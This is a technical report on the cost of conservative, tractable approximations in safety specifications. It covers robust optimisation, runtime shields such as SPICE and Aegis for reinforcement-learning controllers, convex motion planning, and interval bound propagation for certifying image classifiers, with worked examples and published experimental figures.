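# The Price of Tractable Conservative Approximations in Safety Specifications

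## Why safety specifications are made stricter than they need to be

A safety specification states precisely which behaviours of a system count as safe. Engineers write specifications for robots, operating systems and neural networks, and use computers to check whether the systems meet them. For many specifications, an exact check would take more time or memory than anyone has, and for some, no general method of checking exists. Designers of checking tools therefore substitute a stricter condition that a computer can evaluate. This substitute, called a conservative approximation, forbids everything the original specification forbids, but may also forbid safe behaviour. In this report, the price of an approximation is the safe behaviour it rules out. This ranges from nothing to everything useful the system could do, and people who find the approximation too restrictive may weaken the safeguard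 or switch it off.

### A robot and a forbidden area

A warehouse robot works in a hall measuring 20 metres by 20, with a forbidden square 4 metres on a side in the middle. The specification, written φ, is that the robot always stays outside the square. Whether the robot is safe depends on its speed and heading as well as its position, because it cannot stop instantly. At its top speed of 2 metres per second, with a braking deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres to stop (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). At 0.2 metres per second it needs 2 centimetres. If braking is the only emergency manoeuvre, the safe set consists of every combination of position, speed and heading from which the robot can avoid touching the square by braking at once.

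A checker accepts or refuses each command for the robot. It is sound if it never accepts a command that takes the robot out of the safe set, and complete if it accepts every command that keeps the robot inside. Refusing a safe command is a false rejection. Either property is easy to get alone, since a checker that refuses everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Soundness depends on the checker's model of the system. If the floor is wet and the brakes are weaker than in the model, a checker that is sound under the model can still let the robot slide into the square.

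A shield checks each action that the controller proposes while the system runs, and blocks or replaces any action it cannot show to be safe, in this case by braking. A verifier checks the whole control program or neural network beforehand and accepts or rejects it once. When a shield rejects a safe action, the robot loses that one action, though a long run of such rejections can bring the robot to a standstill. When a verifier rejects a safe program, the programmer has to rewrite it or give it up.

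For neural networks that classify images, the usual specification is robustness: the label must not change when the image changes slightly. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, state it for a network f, an image x₀ with the correct label y₀, and a small distance ε:

for every x′ in which no input value differs from x₀ by more than ε, the largest output of f(x′) is the one for y₀.

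In one benchmark, ε is 2/255, so each colour value may change by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. To check the property exactly, a verifier must find the smallest margin between the output for y₀ and the output for any other label, over all permitted images x′. The network is robust at x₀ if that margin is positive.

### Why exact checks are out of reach

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function and the smallest margin is easy to compute. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off, which for a thousand units is more than 10³⁰⁰. Good algorithms rule out most patterns without checking them individually, but no algorithm can solve the verification problem quickly for every network unless P = NP, because the problem is NP-complete. Kaulen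 and colleagues cite proofs of this by Katz and colleagues from 2017 and by Sälzer and Lange from 2021. Complete verifiers use a procedure called branch and bound. They quickly compute a sound lower limit on the margin, and if that limit is too loose to decide whether the property holds, they split the problem into cases and repeat the process on each. On difficult properties, they still often fail to finish with any reasonable amount of computation.

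For general computer programs the obstacle is more basic, because no procedure can tell exactly which ones are safe. Any harmless program P can be extended so that it writes to a forbidden part of memory after P finishes. The extended program is unsafe exactly when P finishes. A checker that accepted every safe program and refused every unsafe one could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. A verifier that always returns an answer must then accept some unsafe programs or refuse some safe ones. A sound verifier never accepts an unsafe program, so it must refuse some safe ones. Real computers have finite memory, so the question is decidable in principle, but they have far too many possible memory states for this to help.

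The number of possible command sequences also grows exponentially with time. A controller that picks one of five commands ten times a second has 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, sequences in ten seconds. Many sequences lead to the same situation, so tools can track situations instead. But each added variable multiplies the number of situations, and six variables with a hundred values each already give 10¹².

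### The substitution

The common way out is to replace φ by another condition φ′ such that

φ′ ⇒ φ,

which means that whatever satisfies φ′ also satisfies φ. A checker that decides φ′ correctly is then sound for φ. It is complete for φ only if the two conditions happen to coincide. Designers can repeat the step and replace φ′ by a still stricter φ″. Soundness survives any number of such replacements, while the false rejections accumulate.

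For the robot, φ′ could be a fixed margin: after each command, the robot must still be at least 2 metres from the square, measured along the hall's length or its width. The shield can ignore speed and heading and only has to compare two distances with a limit. The rule is sound because the robot never needs more than 2 metres to stop. But it also refuses every command that would bring a very slow robot within 2 metres of the square, even though a 2-centimetre margin would be enough. A computer could check the exact condition just as well in a hall this simple, but it often could not if a neural network controlled the robot and other vehicles were present.

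Three ways of constructing φ′ recur in practice:

- Interval bounds give each quantity in a calculation a lower and an upper limit of its own and ignore how the quantities depend on one another. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic places x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0.
- A convex relaxation replaces a set that is hard to search by a larger convex set, one without dents or holes, that contains it. If the larger set holds no violation, neither does the original, but a violation in the added part leads to a false rejection.
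- A single-region restriction applies where the safe set is a union of convex pieces, like the four overlapping strips of floor around the forbidden square, and it confines the system to one of them (the result of swapping an "and" with an "or" in the formula). A robot under this restriction can move freely on its own side of the square and can never drive round to the other.

### Three losses that are easy to confuse

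A safe system usually achieves less than an unrestricted one, and the checker may account for only part of the difference. In the warehouse, the difference has three parts. The specification itself forbids a square of 16 square metres, which would be closed to the robot even with a perfect checker. Suppose next that the robot's position sensor can be wrong by half a metre in each direction. The robot must then keep its measured position out of a square of 5 metres by 5, so uncertainty about the world closes another 9 square metres. Finally, the shield adds its fixed margin of 2 metres, which enlarges the closed area to 9 metres by 9. The approximation therefore closes a further 56 square metres, almost all of which are safe for a crawling robot.

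Only this last loss, of 56 square metres, is the price in the strict sense. It is 15 per cent of the 375 square metres that an exact check with the same sensor would leave open. The distinction matters because a better sensor recovers the 9 square metres, whereas recovering the 56 takes a better checker. The price also depends on what the robot is doing. When it heads for the square at full speed, it needs the 2 metres anyway, so the price of the margin is zero.

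Published figures often combine these losses. Kaulen and colleagues note that networks trained to be easy to verify generally do far worse on unaltered images than ordinary networks. Part of that drop is due to the specification, because adversarial training, which aims at robustness without any certificate, also lowers accuracy. Another part may be due to insufficient tuning. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned the training methods more thoroughly, most of the methods gave better combinations of accuracy and certified robustness than earlier publications had reported.

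The loss from a conservative approximation can be measured in several ways, which need not agree. One measure is the share of safe behaviour that the checker refuses, as with the floor space above; the share it allows is the permissiveness of the shield or verifier. Another is the performance lost, in reward for a robot or in accuracy for a classifier. A shield may refuse half of all safe actions with little loss of performance if good ones remain, but refusing even one action can put the goal out of reach if no other action leads there. In the extreme case, which averages can hide, the checker permits nothing although a safe course exists.

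### The vocabulary of robust optimisation

The terms for this trade-off come largely from robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics for finding the best decision that remains acceptable for every value the uncertain data might take. A. L. Soyster proposed the idea for linear problems in 1973, and several groups revived it around 1997.

A chance constraint requires a condition to hold with probability at least 1 − ε. In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski give two reasons why such constraints are hard to handle exactly. Computing the probability is NP-hard even for one linear inequality with independent, uniformly distributed errors, and the set of acceptable decisions is usually not convex, which makes it hard to search for the best one. Simulation helps little when ε is small, because checking a single candidate takes on the order of 1/ε samples. In *On Safe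 Tractable Approximations of Chance Constrained Linear Matrix Inequalities*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski therefore replace the constraint with a "safe tractable approximation", a system of convex constraints that a computer can evaluate efficiently and whose solutions all satisfy the original (φ′ ⇒ φ).

Requiring an approximation to be safe and tractable does not limit how strict it can be, since a condition that rejects every decision meets both requirements. Nemirovski (2007), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, adds a requirement of tightness for constraints that must hold under all errors up to a level ρ. An approximation has tightness factor ϑ if every decision it rejects at level ρ would violate the constraint at some error within level ϑρ. For one class of problems the factor is π/2, so the approximation accepts every decision that would satisfy the constraint under errors up to 57 per cent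 larger than required. Such guarantees, available before anyone runs the system, are rare. This one limits excess strictness only as measured by the size of the errors, however, and a small excess by that measure can still cost a lot of money or greatly reduce performance.

*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2001; journal version 2004) introduced the phrase "price of robustness" for the loss in the objective that a planner accepts in return for a lower probability of violating a constraint. Its example is a knapsack problem in which the planner chooses from 200 items to maximise total value within a weight limit of 4,000. Each item's weight may differ from its nominal value by up to 10 per cent, and a parameter Γ sets how many weights may take their worst values at once. With Γ at zero, the best load is worth 5,592. Full protection, as in Soyster's method, lowers this by 5.5 per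 cent to 5,283. With Γ at 36.8, the value is 5,506, a loss of 1.54 per cent, and the probability of an overload is at most 0.57 per cent.

These numbers let us roughly separate the losses. Bertsimas and Sim were willing to accept a 1 per cent chance of overload. If that is the specification, the load worth 5,506 meets it, and full protection, which is a conservative approximation of it, loses at least 223, or 4 per cent. Most of the apparent loss from robustness then comes from guarding against a coincidence of errors that will practically never happen. The gain from relaxing full protection was much smaller on an industrial planning problem with at most 29 uncertain coefficients in any constraint. Full protection against 2 per cent errors worsened the objective by 7.11 per cent, and accepting a 2.3 per cent chance of violation reduced this only to 6.90 per cent.

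Much of the field's confidence that protection against data errors sacrifices little performance rests on a test of 90 problems from NETLIB, a public library of linear optimisation problems, reported in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000). According to *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002), the test treated coefficients as exact if they appeared in equations or were simple fractions, and treated the rest, such as 8.598819, as measurements that might be slightly off. Random errors of just 0.01 per cent were enough to make the ordinary optimal solution break some constraint by more than half of its limit in 13 of the 90 problems. Robust solutions removed this danger, and Nemirovski puts the loss in the objective at no more than 0.4 per cent for errors of 0.01 per cent, and no more than 1 per cent for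 errors of 0.1 per cent. With errors of 1 per cent, four problems had no robust solution; of the other 86, 77 lost at most 1 per cent and none lost more than 10 per cent.

The NETLIB test measures the loss due to uncertainty. A linear problem with interval errors in its coefficients becomes a somewhat larger linear problem, which a computer solves exactly, without approximation. The low figures are therefore no evidence that conservative approximations cause little loss.

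An antenna design in the 2002 survey by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski shows how much performance is lost to uncertainty and how much to excess caution. The aim was to minimise unwanted reception from the side. The best design on paper reached 0.018, but errors of 0.1 per cent in building it raised the level to between 97 and 536. A design that treated the errors as random and independent reached 0.065 and held that level despite them. A design that allowed for every error taking its worst value at once reached only 0.110. The increase from 0.018 to 0.065 is roughly the effect of uncertainty, and the further increase to 0.110 comes from ignoring that independent errors seldom all take their worst values together.

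Nemirovski also reports an experiment that isolates the effect of the approximation, using 768 randomly generated inventory problems over ten periods, with demand uncertain by 10 to 50 per cent. In the exact version, each order may depend in any way on the demand seen so far. That version is usually intractable, but these problems were small enough to solve, and all of them had a solution. One conservative restriction required orders to be a linear function of past demand plus a constant, and it did not raise the cost in any of the 768 cases. A stricter one required the planner to fix all orders in advance. It did not raise the cost in 38 per cent of the cases, raised it by up to a factor of two in 23 per cent, and multiplied it by between 2 and 1,000 in another 25 per cent. The remaining 15 per cent (the shares are rounded) had no solution under this restriction. The specification and the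 uncertainty were the same in all three versions, so the differences came entirely from the choice of φ′.

In *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization*, Roos and den Hertog (2017) warn that when a robust problem has no solution, or only a very expensive one, people may in practice use the unprotected solution instead. They propose a compromise that caps the expected total violation rather than forbidding every violation. For some NETLIB problems, full protection against 1 per cent errors raised the cost by more than 4 per cent, while their method guarded against over half of the violation and raised the cost by 0.1 per cent. The method lowers the cost by relaxing φ, so its solution can break constraints that the original specification treated as absolute.

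## A robot shield that must stay in one safe region

*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) presents SPICE (Symbolic Preconditions for Constrained Exploration), a shield for robots and other machines that use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, receives rewards and gradually adjusts how it chooses. It makes many mistakes while learning, and on a real machine some of them cause damage. Unlike the method of Roos and den Hertog, SPICE leaves φ in force but checks a simplified version of it.

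SPICE simplifies the check by replacing the model of the machine with a linear one plus an error margin, looking only a few steps ahead, and requiring the machine to stay in one convex piece of the safe set during those steps. The error margin and the single-region restriction make the check stricter than φ, so they can cause false rejections. The short look-ahead makes it laxer, because the shield can accept an action that leads to an unavoidable violation just after the last step it examines.

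### From a proposed action to a safe one

SPICE starts without a model of the machine. In the first round, the controller acts at random and without protection, and SPICE fits a model M to the recorded data. M predicts the next state from the current state x and the action u. From then on, the controller trains mostly in simulation on M, and the shield checks every action the controller takes on the real machine. The new data improve M, which in turn improves the shield.

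When the controller proposes an action u₀* in state x₀, the shield proceeds as follows:

1. It replaces M near x₀ and u₀* with a linear approximation, x′ = Ax + Bu + c + Δ. Here A and B are matrices, c is a vector, and Δ is an unknown error whose entries all lie between −ε and ε.
2. It writes down the condition that the next H states, x₁ to x_H, are all safe. H is called the horizon.
3. It works backwards from x_H to x₁, replacing each state with its expression in terms of the previous state and action, and giving Δ its worst value. What remains is a condition on the actions alone.
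4. Among the action sequences that meet this condition, it finds one whose first action is as close as possible to u₀*. The machine carries out that first action, and the shield starts again from the new state.

Working backwards yields a weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a given condition on its output. Edsger Dijkstra developed the idea in the 1970s for reasoning about programs. If a program adds 1 to x and the result must be positive, the weakest precondition is x > −1. In SPICE, the linear model takes the place of the program. If the safe set has only flat faces, every substitution produces linear inequalities, and the last step is a quadratic program that minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. Standard solvers handle such problems quickly.

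### A car just below the speed limit

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the method with a car that travels at speed 0.9 under a speed limit of 1 (the example has no units). In each step an acceleration a changes the speed v to v + 0.1a plus some noise between −0.01 and 0.01. With a horizon of two steps, the shield requires v₁ ≤ 1 and v₂ ≤ 1. Substituting backwards, with the noise at +0.01 in both steps, gives

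0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1,

which simplifies to a₀ ≤ 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8.

Suppose the controller proposes a₀ = 1. In the paper, the shield changes this to 0.8. This result requires that a₁ cannot be negative, meaning that the car cannot brake. If the car can brake, a₁ = −0.1 satisfies the second inequality and the shield returns 0.9.

The limit of 0.9 rejects no safe accelerations, because the noise can reach 0.01 and, at any higher acceleration, could then push the car over the speed limit in the first step. The error from linearising the model, by contrast, has one definite value for a given state and action, but the shield has only a bound on it. Suppose that this bound is 0.01, that there is no noise, and that the actual error is always 0.002. Accelerations up to 0.98 are then safe for a car that can brake, but the shield still rejects those above 0.9 because of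 the linear approximation.

Even with real noise, the worst case is exact only for actions fixed in advance. Suppose the car starts at speed 1 and must stay between 0.985 and 1.015. Over two steps, noise alone can shift the speed by 0.02 either way, so no pair of accelerations fixed in advance is sure to keep it in that range, and the shield rejects every pair. A driver who sees the speed after the first step and corrects it stays within 0.01 of 1. SPICE also adjusts its actions at every step, but its check does not account for these adjustments. The planner in Nemirovski's inventory problems also lost performance by having to fix all orders in advance.

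### One region at a time

The safe set in the car example is convex, but a safe set with obstacles in it usually is not. SPICE describes such a set as a union of N convex regions with flat faces. The exact condition is

φ: for every step j, some region i contains xⱼ.

Different steps may use different regions, so a computer that spells out φ case by case can face Nᴴ combinations. With four regions, as in the warehouse, and a horizon of five steps, there are 4⁵ = 1,024. Anderson and colleagues swap the "and" over the steps with the "or" over the regions:

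φ′: some region i contains xⱼ for every step j.

This leaves N cases, or four in the warehouse, and the shield solves one quadratic program for each. (If the model has an error term, treating the regions separately can make the condition slightly stricter again, because one region must then suffice for every value of the error.)

To illustrate the swap, Anderson and colleagues use a robot in a plane with the safe set "x ≥ 2 or y ≤ 1", so that only the upper left is forbidden. In each step the position changes by 0.1 times the velocity, and the velocity by 0.1 times the acceleration. For a horizon of two steps the conditions are

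φ: (x₁ ≥ 2 or y₁ ≤ 1) and (x₂ ≥ 2 or y₂ ≤ 1)

φ′: (x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≥ 2) or (y₁ ≤ 1 and y₂ ≤ 1).

With the dynamics substituted, φ′ becomes

(x₀ + 0.1vˣ ≥ 2 and x₀ + 0.2vˣ + 0.01aˣ ≥ 2) or (y₀ + 0.1vʸ ≤ 1 and y₀ + 0.2vʸ + 0.01aʸ ≤ 1).

A robot at (1.85, 0.84) has velocity (1, 1) and can accelerate between −1 and 1 in each direction. After one step it is at (1.95, 0.94), which is safe because y ≤ 1. After two steps it is at about (2.05, 1.04), which is safe because x ≥ 2. Acceleration shifts the second position by at most 0.01 in each direction, so every available action is safe. The shield blocks all of them because it requires both positions to be in the same safe region. The first position is outside the region x ≥ 2, and keeping the second position in the region y ≤ 1 would require a vertical acceleration of −4.

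The shield itself lets the robot get into this state. One step earlier, at (1.75, 0.74), the next two positions both satisfy y ≤ 1, and the shield accepts every action. When it then finds no acceptable sequence, SPICE switches to a simple backup controller, which cannot always guarantee safety, so a condition that is too strict can make the robot less safe. The paper's safety theorem does not cover this case. It guarantees that the state after i steps is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ, where δ is the chance that the model is off by more than ε in one step, but only if some action sequence satisfies the shield's condition at every step.

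### Overlapping regions

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the swap rules out some safe action sequences. In an appendix they argue that the damage is limited when the regions overlap, because the machine can stay in one region until it reaches the overlap and continue in the other from there. They also consider regions that do not overlap:

- If two regions do not touch, no continuous path leads from one directly to the other without passing through unsafe states.
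- If they share a face, the designer can add a third region that overlaps both and leaves the safe set as a whole unchanged.
- If they share less than a face, such as a single point in the plane, every crossing comes arbitrarily close to unsafe states, and with any noise at all nobody could guarantee its safety.

This argument applies to continuous paths, but the shield checks positions only at intervals. In the corner example, the overlap (x ≥ 2 and y ≤ 1) is a quarter of the plane, but the robot crosses it close to its corner. On the straight line from (1.95, 0.94) to (2.05, 1.04), the robot is in the overlap only between (2, 0.99) and (2.01, 1), which is a tenth of the line's length. The shield checks only the two endpoints, so it never checks a position in the overlap.

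With a longer horizon, the shield also rejects turns that stay farther from the corner. SPICE used a five-step horizon in its main experiments. Suppose a robot starts at (1.85, 0.65) with the same velocity and acceleration limits as before. It is in the overlap after two steps, at about (2.05, 0.85), and still there after three, at about (2.15, 0.95). Every action sequence is safe, but the shield again rejects them all. The first position has x < 2 and the fifth has y ≥ 1.05 even under full braking, so no single region contains both. To pass, the robot must be able to stay in one region for the whole horizon, which in practice means slowing down before the corner. In the two-step example, a robot on the same diagonal always has an acceptable action if its speed in each direction is at most 0.2.

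The designer can also add a third region, the half-plane y ≤ x − 1, which lies entirely within the safe set and runs diagonally past the corner. With this region, the shield at (1.85, 0.84) allows every pair of accelerations in which the vertical one exceeds the horizontal one by at most 1. It then blocks an eighth of the available actions instead of all of them, but it has to solve one more quadratic program. This is a workaround, since the third region adds nothing to the safe set and an exact check would not need it. Such a region is easy to find in a plane, but finding one gets harder as the number of state variables grows.

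### What the experiments measured

Anderson and colleagues tested SPICE on ten simulated control tasks, including adaptive cruise control (acc), a pendulum and robots that must avoid obstacles. They compared it with CPO (constrained policy optimisation), which learns without a model of the machine, and with CSC-MBPO. The latter is a variant of SPICE in which a neural network, trained to predict long-term danger, takes the place of the weakest precondition. They counted the safety violations during training. On two tasks, road and noisy-road, no method had any. The table lists the other eight, starting with the task where SPICE had the largest advantage over CSC-MBPO:

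| Task | SPICE | CSC-MBPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| mountain-car | 6 | 2,389 | 2,374 |
| obstacle | 2 | 124 | 708 |
| pendulum | 1,211 | 2,610 | 1,933 |
| road-2d | 41 | 64 | 103 |
| noisy-road-2d | 31 | 37 | 286 |
| obstacle2 | 1,861 | 1,773 | 5,592 |
| car-racing | 1,169 | 1,047 | 2,047 |
| acc | 286 | 137 | 684 |

On average, SPICE had 89 per cent fewer violations than CPO and 73 per cent fewer than CSC-MBPO. These averages are geometric means of the per-task ratios, and two tasks, mountain-car and obstacle, dominate them. Without those two tasks, SPICE had 64 per cent fewer violations than CPO and about 8 per cent fewer than CSC-MBPO. SPICE's rewards were close to CPO's in most tasks and about the same as CSC-MBPO's.

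SPICE did worse than CSC-MBPO on acc, car-racing and obstacle2. Anderson and colleagues suggest this is because the linear approximation introduces error and the short horizon can miss dangers that a network trained on long-term outcomes would detect. But very long horizons led to more violations on acc, mountain-car and noisy-road-2d, because the error margin grows with every step until no action sequence satisfies the condition and the backup controller takes over. A horizon of five steps worked well on most tasks.

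These experiments do not isolate the effect of the single-region restriction, because CPO and CSC-MBPO measure danger in other ways and neither checks the exact φ. Isolating it would require running the same shield with φ and with φ′ on the same tasks, as Nemirovski did with his inventory problems, and counting the actions that only φ′ excludes. The good rewards suggest that the restriction seldom made the goal unreachable on these ten tasks, but it is unknown how often it forced a detour or brought in the backup controller.

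### Shields for convex safe sets

Some shields avoid the problem of several regions by accepting only convex safe sets. One of them, Aegis, builds on an earlier method usually called VRL, from *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019). VRL starts from a trained neural controller and constructs a simple program that imitates it. It also looks for a polynomial E of the state that serves as a barrier. E must be positive in every unsafe state, be at most zero in every initial state, and never increase while the program is in control. The program then keeps the machine in the set E ≤ 0 forever. At run time, the shield predicts the next state under the network's action and accepts the action if that state lies in the set. Otherwise it uses the program's action. Looking one step ahead is enough because the program can keep the machine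 safe from any state in the set.

The set E ≤ 0 can be much smaller than the safe set without any visible effect. In one pendulum task the difference was substantial, yet the shield never interrupted the network, which stayed well away from danger on its own. In more demanding tasks the shape of the barrier matters, and Zhu and colleagues measured how much by varying the degree of the polynomial. Higher degrees allow more complicated shapes but take more computation:

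- For a pendulum, going from degree 4 to degree 8 reduced the number of interventions from 40,542 to 30,787, and the extra running time due to the shield rose only from 7.8 to 8.8 per cent.
- For a self-driving car, the same change reduced interventions by 4 per cent and raised the extra running time from 7 to 27 per cent.
- For a platoon of eight cars, going from degree 2 to degree 4 reduced interventions by 14 per cent and tripled the time needed to find a barrier. At degree 8 the search did not finish within two hours.

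Because the specification stayed the same throughout, these differences come much closer to measuring the unnecessary strictness an approximation adds than the comparison of SPICE with its rivals does. But they show only how much stricter one approximation is than another, and some of the remaining interventions are necessary. In the benchmark with the most interventions, an oscillator with 18 variables, 74 per cent of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision.

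*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) presents Aegis, a shield that replaces the polynomial with a test that needs less computation. Aegis computes what a simple linear controller would do and overrides the network whenever the two commands differ by more than a threshold. On eight control systems, Aegis intervened an average of 313 times in 1,000 runs, compared with 473 for VRL. It added 1.28 seconds of running time, compared with 2.76 for VRL, and took 112 seconds to construct, compared with 337. Neither shield allowed a violation, whereas the unprotected networks violated the specification in 7.9 per cent of runs.

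Shi and colleagues verify that Aegis's linear controller is safe, but they achieve fewer interventions by tuning the threshold in simulation, not by a more exact proof. They look for a value that gives no violations and few unnecessary interventions. Nothing proves that every command within the threshold is safe, so the rule that accepts the network's commands is not a conservative approximation in the strict sense. Aegis also made systems slower to settle. The networks alone needed 13.3 steps on average to bring a system to a steady state. With the shield they needed 23.6, almost as many as the shield's linear controller on its own (25.1).

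Aegis needs a convex safe set because it uses linear programming to find the states from which the linear controller remains safe. Shi and colleagues list this as a limitation, but note that many real constraints, such as bounds on speed, acceleration or joint angles, are convex. If there were an obstacle on the floor, the designer would have to choose one convex part of the floor beforehand, and the robot could never leave it. SPICE requires the robot to stay in one region only for the next H steps, and it chooses the region again at every step.

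Shi and colleagues attribute the same limitation to VRL, but the original paper does not support this. Zhu and colleagues call the search for E "convex", meaning that any mixture of two valid polynomials is also valid, but the set E ≤ 0 can have dents. VRL can also join several such sets with "or", and the network may then move from one to another in a single step. Still, the safe set is a simple box in both examples that Zhu and colleagues work through in detail, so these examples do not show how well VRL would handle obstacles.

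### Choosing a side of each obstacle

Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection*, built a shield that lets the machine pass from one region to another within the shield's horizon. The shield first computes a set containing every state the machine could reach under any permitted action. It describes this set with a polynomial zonotope, a shape that is defined by polynomials in a few parameters and need not be convex. Some of these parameters also determine the action, so the shield can work out directly which actions might lead to a collision.

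An obstacle with flat sides is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each side, and a point is outside the obstacle if it is outside at least one of them. For each obstacle and each short time interval in which a collision is possible, the shield uses yes-or-no variables to choose which half-space the machine must stay outside. It can choose a different one for the next interval, so the machine can go round a corner. This is the original order of "and" and "or", and the number of combinations again grows exponentially. A rectangular obstacle within reach during five intervals gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. The shield has to solve a mixed-integer program, a type of problem that is NP-hard in general.

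The optimisation was fast enough on the tasks that Kochdumper and colleagues tried. It took 0.14 seconds on average on the onboard computer of a model racing car, which moves at most 7 centimetres in that time. In simulated road traffic it took 0.043 seconds. For a small quadrotor it took 0.004 seconds, mainly because the safe region was convex and the program needed no yes-or-no variables. The tasks differ in other ways too, so comparing these times gives only a rough estimate of how much computing time the choice between half-spaces adds.

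In the traffic experiment, the controller without a shield collided in 10 of 2,000 scenarios and reached its goal in 1,907. With the shield, it never collided, and it reached the goal in 1,925. Kochdumper and colleagues then approximated further by merging similar constraints into single, stricter ones, which cut the computing time from 0.043 to 0.035 seconds. The controller still never collided, and it reached the goal in 1,924 scenarios, one fewer than before. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

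Their shield is conservative in other ways. For example, it encloses the reachable states in a somewhat larger set and pushes the sides of obstacles outwards to allow for uncertainty. Finer computation can make these losses as small as desired. To save time, Kochdumper and colleagues also propose replacing a non-convex safe region with its largest convex subset. Their experiments do not test this replacement, which would bring back the single-region restriction.

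### Planning a path through several regions

A planner that works out the whole path before the robot moves has more time to choose among the regions. In *Motion Planning around Obstacles with Convex Optimization*, Marcucci, Petersen and colleagues (2022) divide the free space into convex regions and draw a graph with a node for each region and an edge between any two that intersect. The planner must find a sequence of regions from start to goal and the best curve through them at the same time. The only safety requirement is that the entire path stays in the union of the regions.

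Each region on the route contains one piece of the path, a Bézier curve whose shape depends on a few control points. The curve stays within the smallest convex set around its control points, so if the control points lie in the region, the whole curve does too. The planner therefore checks the whole path, whereas in SPICE the robot can jump over an overlap of regions between two checks. Requiring the control points to lie in the region is a conservative approximation, because it rejects some curves that stay inside the region with some control points outside it. Using more control points makes the approximation less conservative.

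Finding the best path through a graph of convex sets is NP-hard. Marcucci and colleagues first solve a convex relaxation in which the planner assigns each edge a probability between 0 and 1 instead of either taking it or not. They then use these probabilities to draw up to ten routes at random, compute the best curve for each and keep the best one. The relaxation does not add false rejections to the safety check, because the planner uses it only to choose a route and the final curve must still satisfy every constraint. It also gives a lower limit on the quantity being minimised, such as path length. In one example the limit was 10.77 and the path found had a length of 10.96, so it was within 2 per cent of the optimum, and an exact solver confirmed that it was optimal. The method can fail, because there may be no curve that satisfies the constraints along any of the sampled routes.

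The planner solves problems with many variables in a few seconds, whereas older mixed-integer planners can take several minutes even for small ones. Researchers are still developing faster and more general methods. *Implicit Graph Search for Planning on Graphs of Convex Sets* (2024) proposes a better way of solving the same formulation, and more recent papers include *A Unified and Scalable Method for Optimization over Graphs of Convex Sets* (2025) and *Sampling-based Certified Planning with Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026). A few seconds is acceptable before a robot sets off, but too long for a shield that must check a new action every tenth of a second. SPICE has to make these checks throughout training, which is why it solves N small quadratic programs instead.

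## Image classifiers certified with interval bounds

SPICE and similar shields deal with machines that have a handful of state variables, but an image classifier has far more inputs. Even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the sound method that needs the least computation to verify robustness to small changes in all of them. It computes an interval bound for every unit of the network, one layer at a time. On an ordinary network the bounds soon become too wide to prove anything, so engineers train networks specifically to keep them narrow. The main drawback of the approximation is the accuracy lost through this training.

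### Interval bounds, layer by layer

In a ReLU network, a layer forms weighted sums of its inputs, z′ = Wz + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. It then applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every sum. IBP gives each input of the layer a centre μ and a radius r, meaning that the true value lies between μ − r and μ + r. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, give the rule for the weighted sums:

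μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r.

Here |W| is W without its minus signs, so positive and negative weights both widen the interval. ReLU never falls when its input rises, so the verifier can turn an interval from l to u into one from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). After the last layer, the verifier certifies the image if the lower bound on the correct label's output is higher than the upper bound on every other label's output. The whole process takes about twice as long as running the network.

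A network with one input and two ReLU units shows where the method loses precision:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), for x between −1 and 1.

1. The input has centre 0 and radius 1.
2. The first unit receives x, which lies between −1 and 1. The second receives 2x − 1, with centre −1 and radius 2, so between −3 and 1.
3. After ReLU, both values lie between 0 and 1 (centre 0.5, radius 0.5).
4. The output subtracts the second value from the first. Its centre is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and its radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so IBP places it between −1 and 1.

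The function f is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and returns to 0 at x = 1, so its true range is 0 to 0.5, a quarter as wide as the IBP interval. The intervals for the two units are exact, and the error arises only when the last step combines them. An output of 1 would require the first unit to give 1, which requires x = 1, and the second to give 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5. IBP allows this combination because it does not track that both units depend on the same x. If the specification were that f(x) stays above −0.5, the network would satisfy it but IBP would fail to certify it.

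### What interval bounds can and cannot prove

The size of the error depends on how a network computes its function. The following network gives the same output as f for every x between −1 and 1:

g(x) = ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x)).

The first inner unit lies between 0 and 0.5 and the second between 0 and 1.5, so the outer unit's input lies between −1.5 and 0.5. ReLU raises the lower bound to 0, which gives the exact range of 0 to 0.5. Replacing f by g is only a partial workaround. For x between 0.25 and 0.75, g lies between 0.25 and 0.5, but IBP still gives 0 to 0.5.

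*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2020) proved that a network can always be rewritten so that interval bound propagation (IBP) gives tight enough bounds. For every continuous function on a closed, bounded region and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and lets IBP compute the function's range on every box in the region to within δ.

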